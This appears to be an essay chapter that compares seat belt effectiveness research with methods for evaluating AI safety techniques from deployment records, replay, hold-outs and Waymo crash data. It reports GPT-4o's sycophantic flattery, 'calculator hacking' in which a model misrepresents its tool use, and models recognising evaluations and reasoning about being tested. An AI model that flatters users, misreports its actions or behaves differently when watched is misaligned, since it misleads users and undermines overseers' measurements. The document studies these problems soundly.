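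### Whether belted drivers take more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made *risk compensation* famous by arguing that drivers have less reason to avoid a crash once a safety device has made it less harmful to them. Peltzman studied 1960s rules on car design, not laws that make people wear belts. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains that the rules required cars to have belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman argued that crashes had become less deadly but more frequent.

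Later studies mostly found a smaller driver response than Peltzman's 1975 study did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said the remaining disagreement is about the size of the response.

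The British academic John Adams applied the idea to belt laws in *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (1982), which compared countries that together had more than 80% of the world's cars. It found that deaths fell more after the 1973 oil crisis in countries without belt laws than in those with them. The transport department commissioned a critique of this work from J. E. Isles, who also found no detectable effect of the laws on death rates in eight European countries. Isles's report is dated April 1981, three months before Parliament's main debate on the law, but the department did not publish it. *New Scientist* revealed its existence in 1985, as Adams recounts in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*.

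Suppressing the report was a poor way to make policy, but its finding is weak evidence that belt laws fail. Many early laws changed belt use only modestly. West Germany's law raised it from 32% to 50%, and Evans's formula predicts that this increase would cut deaths by 7% among the people covered and by a smaller percentage among all road users. The oil crisis also affected countries differently, and those differences could easily hide an effect of that size.

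Britain provides better evidence for risk compensation. In *Seat belts*, Adams points to the ratio of pedestrians and cyclists killed to car occupants killed. It fell from 0.96 in 1970 to 0.81 in 1982, rose to 1.00 in the year of the law, and did not drop below 0.81 until 1989. But the ratio would also rise if belts saved people in cars. If car occupant deaths fell by 19% and nothing else changed, it would go from 0.81 to 0.81/0.81 = 1.00.

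Harvey and Durbin's estimates are harder to dismiss because they treat each group separately.

| Group | Change in deaths | Change in deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front passengers | −25% | −30% |
| Rear passengers | +27% | +3% |
| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

Deaths rose in the last three groups, which the law did not cover. The increase was highly significant for rear passengers and of borderline significance for pedestrians and cyclists. Harvey and Durbin concluded that the rise was real but could not explain it. They were reluctant to blame riskier driving, partly because it should also have injured more people, and none of the increases in the last column was statistically significant. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain*, a 1985 technical paper, had attributed the changes among other road users to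 ordinary fluctuations.

Some of the people killed in rear seats may have moved there to avoid wearing a belt. The statistician D. H. Jones offered data suggesting this, and Evans finds it convincing. Such a move would also explain why deaths fell more among front passengers than among drivers, since fewer passengers would have been sitting in front.

Evans adds that if the 27% reflected a general rise in severe crashes, belts would have to be implausibly effective to cut drivers' deaths by 18%. With those numbers, the recruitment formula gives an effectiveness of about 54%. That is well above 41% but below the 61% implied by the relative risk of 0.39 that Cummings and colleagues defend, so Evans's argument is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the lower estimate.

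Results from the American states are mixed. Wagenaar and colleagues found no change in deaths among rear passengers, or among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, when the eight laws took effect. But according to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), a 1991 study by William Evans (not Leonard Evans) and John Graham compared states and found a significant increase in deaths among people outside cars.

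Researchers have also looked for riskier driving on the road. Evans and colleagues found no sign that drivers in Ontario, where a law had raised belt use from 14% to 51%, followed the car in front more closely than drivers in Michigan, which had no law. Another team measured speeds, following distances and responses to yellow lights in Newfoundland before and after its law, using Nova Scotia for comparison, and found no increase in risk-taking. These studies could miss a small change, but only a large one would cancel the whole benefit of a belt. If a belt is 42% effective, its wearer would have to be in 1/(1 − 0.42) = 1.72 times as many severe crashes to face the same risk of death as before, and Evans argues that insurers would have noticed even a fifth of that increase.

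Motorcycle helmet laws provide a test in the opposite direction, because about half the American states repealed theirs after 1976. Deaths rose in 24 of 27 comparisons with states that kept their laws, by 25 ± 4% on average, so riders did not become careful enough to make up for the missing helmets.

Risk compensation seems to occur where people have strong reasons to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963–73 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers are paid to go fast, so their behavior is probably better evidence about the theory than about commuters.

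### When states choose their own laws

Comparing belt use with deaths across American states has a problem similar to that of comparing wearers with non-wearers. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, and a state with rising deaths may promote belts harder. Either would make belts look useless or harmful. Cohen and Einav tried to remove this problem using data on all states and the District of Columbia for 1983–97.

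In a plain regression, states with higher belt use had more occupant deaths per mile. Comparing each state only with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country, reversed the relationship. A 1% increase in belt use was then associated with 0.05% fewer occupant deaths.

Finally, Cohen and Einav used the laws as *instruments*, meaning things that change belt use but have no other connection with deaths. They estimated how much each type of law raised use, then related deaths only to the part of belt use predicted from the laws. Secondary enforcement raised use by about 11 percentage points and primary enforcement by about 22. The estimated effect on occupant deaths more than doubled, to a fall of 0.13% for each 1% increase in use. In another version of the model, each additional percentage point of use saved 136 lives a year.

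This works only if the timing of the laws was unrelated to trends in deaths. Cohen and Einav point out that every state except New Hampshire eventually passed a law, and that the date depended on matters such as the governor's agenda and arguments about individual rights. They also found no significant relationship between earlier trends in deaths and when a state acted. The laws must also affect deaths only by increasing belt use, which would be false if a state launched a wider road safety campaign at the same time.

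Belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28% fewer deaths to 0.20% more for each 1% increase in belt use. About 5,000 such people died each year, compared with 35,000 vehicle occupants, so even the upper end would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved in cars. One result points towards risk compensation. In one version of the model, primary laws were associated with about 8% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav could not explain this increase, and it disappeared in the other version.

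Cohen and Einav's estimates imply that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Evans's formula gives about 5,300, close to the government's figure, because it assumes that the last drivers to buckle up are the most dangerous. Cohen and Einav looked for signs that an extra percentage point of use saves more lives when use is already high, and found none. Few states in their data had reached such high rates, so these forecasts extrapolate beyond most of the data.

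Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the results and extended the data to 2019, adding years in which 21 more states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer estimator, because the older method can compare states just adopting a law with states that already have one, which distorts the estimate if a law's effect grows over time. Primary laws still cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and deaths in adopting and comparison states had followed parallel trends before the laws. The estimated effect of secondary laws shrank to almost nothing with the new estimator. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but when larger states were given more weight, upgrading to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions.

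### What a law cannot separate

If wearing a belt made drivers crash 10% more often, a double pair estimate would not change, because the deaths of belted drivers and of their passengers would rise together. The increase would appear in the total number of deaths. Maheshri and Winston (2026) make this their main objection to Evans's method in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, and argue that only studies of whole populations are useful for policy.

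They are right that double pair comparison misses changes in driving, but their main evidence that it exaggerates belt effectiveness is mistaken. They attribute the gap between estimates of 40% to 60% from crash data and 10% or less from laws to bias. But the law studies measure the effect of only some people starting to wear belts. In Cohen and Einav's data, average use in states without laws was 30%. If a secondary law adds 11 points to that and a primary law adds 22, Evans's formula gives a fall in deaths of 4% and 8% respectively for belts that are 41% effective. Anderson and colleagues' estimates are 3% to 4% for secondary laws with the older method, and 5% to 9% for primary laws.

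Studies of belt laws measure the combined result of the belt's effectiveness, the true change in use and any change in driving, and many combinations of these give the same total. The table uses the formula with selective recruitment to show how much severe crashes in Britain would have had to change to produce the 20% fall in front-seat deaths.

| True belt use | If belts are 41% effective | If belts are 60% effective |
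|---|---|---|
| As observed, 40% to 90% | 8% more crashes | 34% more |
| A tenth lower, 36% to 81% | 1% more | 19% more |
| A fifth lower, 32% to 72% | 3% fewer | 9% more |

The British figures are therefore consistent with mild risk compensation or none, depending on how many people wore belts at night. Pedestrian casualties help narrow the range, because belts don't protect pedestrians and more dangerous driving should harm them too. Pedestrian deaths rose by 8% and serious injuries did not rise, so increases of 19% or 34% in severe crashes are hard to believe. Belt effectiveness of 60% would fit the figures only if roadside observers had overstated belt use by about a fifth.

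## What deployment records can show about an AI safety technique

An *AI safety technique* is a method built into or around an AI system to reduce a specific kind of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or extra training on how to answer people in distress. Once a technique is in use, its developer can count the harms that still occur. Developers then face much the same problem as seat belt researchers in working out whether the technique caused a low count. The answer depends on who adopted the technique, which harms were recorded, who counted them and what else changed at the same time.

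### Who adopts a technique

Safer drivers start wearing seat belts first, which makes belts look more effective than they are. Deployment records can overstate the effect of an AI safety technique in the same way, if careful developers adopt it first on products that rarely did harm anyway. They can also understate the effect, if a company starts with its riskiest product. In the invented figures below, the technique always halves the number of harmful responses.

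| | Harmful responses per million, product with the technique | Harmful responses per million, product without it | Apparent effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers adopt first | 10 (would be 20) | 100 | 90% |
| Riskiest products adopt first | 50 (would be 100) | 20 | −150% |

In the second row, a technique that works seems to multiply the harm by two and a half.

### Which harms reach the records

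Public databases of AI incidents contain only harm that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and reported. If a chatbot gives a user bad medical advice and the user never connects it with what happened later, no database will include the case. FARS at least includes nearly all traffic deaths, but AI incident databases are missing an unknown share of the harms.

These databases also seldom record total use, so 10 incidents with a technique and 40 without it may mean that four times as many people used the product without it. Double pair comparison doesn't require a count of total use because it uses a second occupant of the same vehicle as a control, but a report about one chatbot conversation contains no comparable control.

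Some techniques change how many failures get noticed. A company that installs a monitor will find failures it used to miss, so its recorded failures may rise while its product becomes safer. The records also depend on how a developer searches for failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find failures from users' responses. This is a sensible way to find problems nobody had thought to test for, but it will tend to miss the ones that users don't react to.

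Compulsory reporting doesn't necessarily supply the missing count. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their self-driving vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points out that companies don't have to report how many miles those vehicles drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

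### Who counts the failures

A developer may report how many dangerous requests its filter blocked. That count depends on the filter's own classifications, so it leaves out the dangerous requests the filter missed and includes harmless ones it blocked by mistake. Crash records have a similar problem when police rely on unbelted survivors to report their own belt use.

When harm is rare, a filter's false alarms can far outnumber the dangerous messages it catches. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter correctly classifies 99% of dangerous messages and 99% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and also blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the messages it blocks are harmless. The belt records of 1977–85 may have had a similar problem. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of blocked and unblocked messages without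 knowing what the filter decided.

Self-driving crash reports can be used to measure how much a record depends on who writes it, because each one has both coded fields and a narrative by the operating company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,450 incidents involving automated driving systems (ADS) from their narratives. In 26 crashes, the coded contact areas showed the self-driving vehicle striking the other one. The language model classified only 7 of these the same way from the narratives, even though its instructions were to consider only where the vehicles touched. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in the coded fields, 46% had a narrative that never mentioned the police. These mismatches could arise without anyone lying, since a company can describe a crash from its own vehicle's point of view.

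### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on an update meant to help ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common. It gives three kinds of evidence, all converted in the table to the percentage fall in failing responses.

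| Type of conversation | Live traffic, compared with GPT-5 of August 2025 | Automated grading of hard test cases, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' grading of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The middle column comes from compliance rates. In the first row, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. GPT-4o is an older model, so the last column uses a different baseline from the others. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different baseline.

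Disagreement among the clinicians may also explain part of it. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, and two people who each mislabelled 15% of responses at random would agree on about 75%. If the failure rate had really fallen by 75%, from 40% to 10%, that much error would have produced recorded rates of 43% and 22%, a drop of 49%. Random errors in recording the outcome make a technique look less effective, just as random errors in recording belt use make seat belts look less effective.

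The update could also look better than it was because OpenAI wrote the detailed guides that define a good response and used them both to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to satisfy a guide without helping people in ways the guide leaves out. The clinicians' grading partly guards against this, though the clinicians had also helped write ideal responses.

In the same period, the company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The 65% figure for self-harm covers the new model and the "additional safeguards" together. Redirecting may also have changed the mix of conversations each model received, which would affect a comparison of live traffic even if no model had improved.

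OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a good deal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million in the spring of that year, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. With so many cases, chance accounts for little of the uncertainty in a 65% fall. The larger doubts are about the grading, the other changes, and whether better replies meant that fewer users came to harm, since none of the three measures covers harm.

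### Running the same conversation twice

The closest match to two people in one crash is two replies to the same conversation, one generated with the technique and one without. The developer takes a random sample of real conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and generates both replies. Graders then label the replies without knowing which is which. The user, the request and everything said so far are the same for both replies, so the danger of the conversation cancels out, as crash severity does in double pair comparison.

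Invented results for a million conversations might look like this.

| | Harmful reply with the technique | Acceptable reply with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply without the technique | 20 | 80 |
| Acceptable reply without the technique | 10 | 999,890 |

Without the technique, 100 replies are harmful, and with it 30 are, so the relative risk is 0.30 and the technique is 70% effective. The technique may have caused the failures in the 10 conversations in the second row, or they may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

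The second row shows why a random sample matters. If the developer tested only conversations in which the old system had failed, the table would have only its first row. It would omit cases in which only the new system fails, and effectiveness would appear to be 1 − 20/100 = 80%. OpenAI's hard test cases have some of this problem because the company built them around conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI says that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

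Replay runs the same conversation with and without the safety technique, so the analyst doesn't need a control occupant or a correction for the seat, as belt researchers did. It resembles a crash test that uses the real mix of crashes. However, no user reads the new replies, so replay can measure harmful replies but not the harm they would cause.

OpenAI has tested replay extensively, but to compare successive models rather than to evaluate a single technique. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with one model, generated the next reply with its successor, and had an AI grader look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave once released, then checked the forecasts against real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million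 conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The researchers registered their forecasts and tests for GPT-5.4 in advance. After the model's release, but before seeing the results, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay came closer to the actual rate than assuming that the old rate would continue. Across all 20 kinds, it was closer for 11, and its average score was no better than the average score from that assumption. Many rates had hardly changed, and replay's errors are larger than a small change.

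OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

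To find the source of the largest errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rate, but this one didn't, so the errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

An imperfect replay environment matters less for evaluating a technique than for forecasting. If the developer replays each conversation with and without the technique, and the environment misses the same share of failures in both cases, the ratio of failures between them is still right. Kahane relied on a similar cancellation when comparing belts with and without pretensioners. The cancellation fails if the technique acts on the part that the environment gets wrong, such as the use of a browsing tool.

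Replay also relies on the sampled conversations being representative of future ones. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning harm may well choose a temporary chat, which would be selective recruitment among conversations. Filters already in use also affect the sample, because if a blocked user gives up, there is no rest of the conversation to replay.

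Another problem is that the earlier turns of each conversation came from the old system. If a replay starts at the tenth message, it misses the effect of a technique that would have calmed an angry user at the second. Replaying one reply also doesn't show whether a user who meets a refusal rephrases the request and succeeds on the third attempt. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve OpenAI's forecasts much, but those forecasts were of the rate of misbehaviour per reply, not what the user finally obtained.

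Outsiders have a harder time because they lack the private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine whether public data can substitute for them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

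### Hold-outs, staggered releases and withdrawals

To learn what users do next, a developer has to study live use. In a *random hold-out*, the developer leaves the technique off for a small, randomly chosen share of users. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything, recorded or not. Belt researchers could never assign belts this way. The ethical objection to withholding belts in a trial is weaker for a new technique whose benefit is still uncertain, but it grows as evidence of a benefit accumulates.

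A hold-out still needs the right outcome measure, applied the same way to both groups. It assumes that users in one group don't affect those in the other, which is false if someone without the filter passes dangerous instructions to someone who has it. It must also run long enough for the harm to show.

A randomised comparison can mislead, as it did with GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these users seemed to like it.

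The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. None of these measures would count flattery as a fault, and flattery would improve some of them. One change in the update was to train the model on those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so part of the test checked whether the model had learned to please people as it was trained to. The random assignment may have worked perfectly, but the test measured the wrong outcomes.

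None of the tests that could delay an OpenAI release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results were good. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision.

The update also combined several changes, including the new training signal, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing one change at a time can't detect such an effect. A developer could instead compare the full release with versions that each leave out one change, but the number of versions grows quickly if any pair of changes might interact.

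The withdrawal is also evidence about the cause. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. If a problem appears with an update and goes away when the company removes the update, the update probably caused it. The same reasoning applies to the Swiss belt law that lapsed and returned. But OpenAI removed all the changes together and had altered the instructions the night before, so we can't tell from the withdrawal alone which change was responsible.

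In a *staggered release*, a developer turns on a technique in different countries or products at different times. The analyst compares the change in those that have just received it with the change over the same weeks in those that don't have it yet, as researchers did with American seat belt laws. This comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the technique. The assumption fails if the developer releases a new filter first in a country with a sudden rise in abuse, because sudden rises often fade on their own.

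Simple before-and-after comparisons are even weaker. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions and other adjustments during each model's use may explain part of that variation, which could easily hide the effect of a technique that cuts failures by a fifth.

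### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The AI record closest to seat belt crash data is that of Waymo's driverless cars, whose crash rates the company publishes in a running comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected at the human rate over the same distance. The count includes crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

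Waymo reports its own crashes but has to estimate the human crash rate it compares them with. It starts with police records of passenger vehicles in injury crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the count to account for this. It then divides by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.

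The human crash rate counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look much safer.

The weighting by place can change the answer considerably. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the method, found that it raised the human crash rate in San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crashes. The human crash rate Waymo currently uses for the city is 6.71. Dividing that by 1.47 to undo the largest adjustment lowers the reduction there from 90% to 85%.

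Empty cars are a more serious problem, because a driverless car between fares has nobody in it to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In one comparison, somebody was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes where the car was occupied, and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. We can combine these figures with Waymo's rates to see roughly how much each choice matters.

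| Version of the comparison | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the allowance for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| As if every Waymo car carried somebody | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| Both changes | 1.04 | 2.56 | 59% |

The last row is probably too harsh, because people do leave some injury crashes unreported. The third row relies on only 80 crashes of occupied cars from before 2025, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day. Waymo also points out that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were 82% less common, a measure that doesn't depend on whether its own car was occupied. The reduction remains large in every version.

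The time of day is harder to allow for, because the state mileage data are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used a new source of mileage data to adjust for it. According to Waymo's (2026) summary of that analysis, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than people driving at the same places and times would have had. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more drivers are drunk or tired, accounted for 189 of the 359.

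Whether the human benchmark should include crashes by distracted, tired or impaired drivers depends on the question. TechSpot notes that the average for human drivers includes them, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against an alert, sober person. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. That is reasonable, but a robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver prevents fewer crashes than one that replaces a drunk driver. Seat belt estimates also depend on whose crashes the analyst takes as the standard.

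The age of the human-driven cars seems to make little difference to the comparison. In an insurance claims study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers in general and 90% lower than those of people driving the newest cars.

In a partly independent check, IIHS researchers went through the companies' reports for 2021–24, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. But IIHS used Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so the agreement is stronger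 evidence that the method is sound than that the records are accurate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's cars did not use freeways in those years, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Crash rates per mile are typically lower on freeways, so including freeway driving in the comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses.

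Jang avoids using mileage by comparing the two vehicles in a single crash, an approach similar to double pair comparison. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so among human drivers the ratio of striking to struck must be 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck.

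The number of times a car is struck measures how much it is on the road. This works only if the car's own behaviour doesn't affect how often others hit it, and a car that brakes abruptly might be hit more often. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary when struck, though that is an indirect test. According to Waymo's figures, rear-end injury crashes fell by 48% and injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%.

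None of this evaluates a particular safety technique. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, and its cars differ from human drivers in sensors, speed, attention and much else. The results also come from only one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, an earlier comparison from 2024, found that in San Francisco Waymo crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while its rival Cruise crashed considerably more often. The study had little data, but averaging the two companies together would have hidden this difference.

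### How rare a harm the records can rule out

Deployment records work best when harm is frequent and quickly visible and the technique has a large effect. Injury crashes meet these conditions, since human drivers would have had about a thousand of them over the same mileage as Waymo. The table shows how many replies each half of a random hold-out would need for an 80% chance of detecting a technique's effect at the usual 5% significance level.

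| Rate of harm without the technique | Technique halves the harm | Technique cuts it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 15 billion |

Sometimes a developer can say only that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the chance of harm in each use is p, the chance of no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that still fits a clean record with 95% confidence:

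(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A million uses without harm show only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in a million. If people then use the system a billion times, that bound still allows 3,000 harms. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that zero or low counts of events gave only bounds on performance, when Waymo had driven far fewer miles than it has now. Waymo still makes no separate claim about deaths because it has driven too few miles. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles.

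Uses of an AI system are often far from independent. When everyone uses the same model, a flaw in an update quickly reaches all of them, as one in GPT-4o did within two days. A million conversations with no noticed harm before the update are therefore weak evidence about the next million. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If people notice only one case in ten, the bound rises to about 30/n.

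An audit needs more than one example to recognise an unfamiliar failure. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. They found none and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 1 in 33,000. The 3/n rule would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000 if one example had been enough. OpenAI puts the detection limit for replay in general at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of a million.

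Developers can look for rare failures by oversampling the conversations most likely to produce them and then correcting for the oversampling. This helps only if the recorded conversations include the situations that cause the failures. New abilities lead to new uses, and users may trust a system more once they think it is safe, much as drivers may take more risks when they feel safer (risk compensation). Replaying last year's conversations can't show either change.

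Purpose-built tests can cover dangers that have not yet arisen in use, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, it labelled as evaluation 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests. In tests of whether a model would secretly pursue its own aims, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 27% of cases, compared with 0.02% in real use. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model acted differently, but graders judged more often in such tests than in replays that reasoning about being tested had affected its decisions.

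Replay is harder to make realistic for AI agents that edit files and run programs, because a developer can't safely run an untested model on live systems. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses in replays of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, another model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, past tool responses, and the code as it was at the time.
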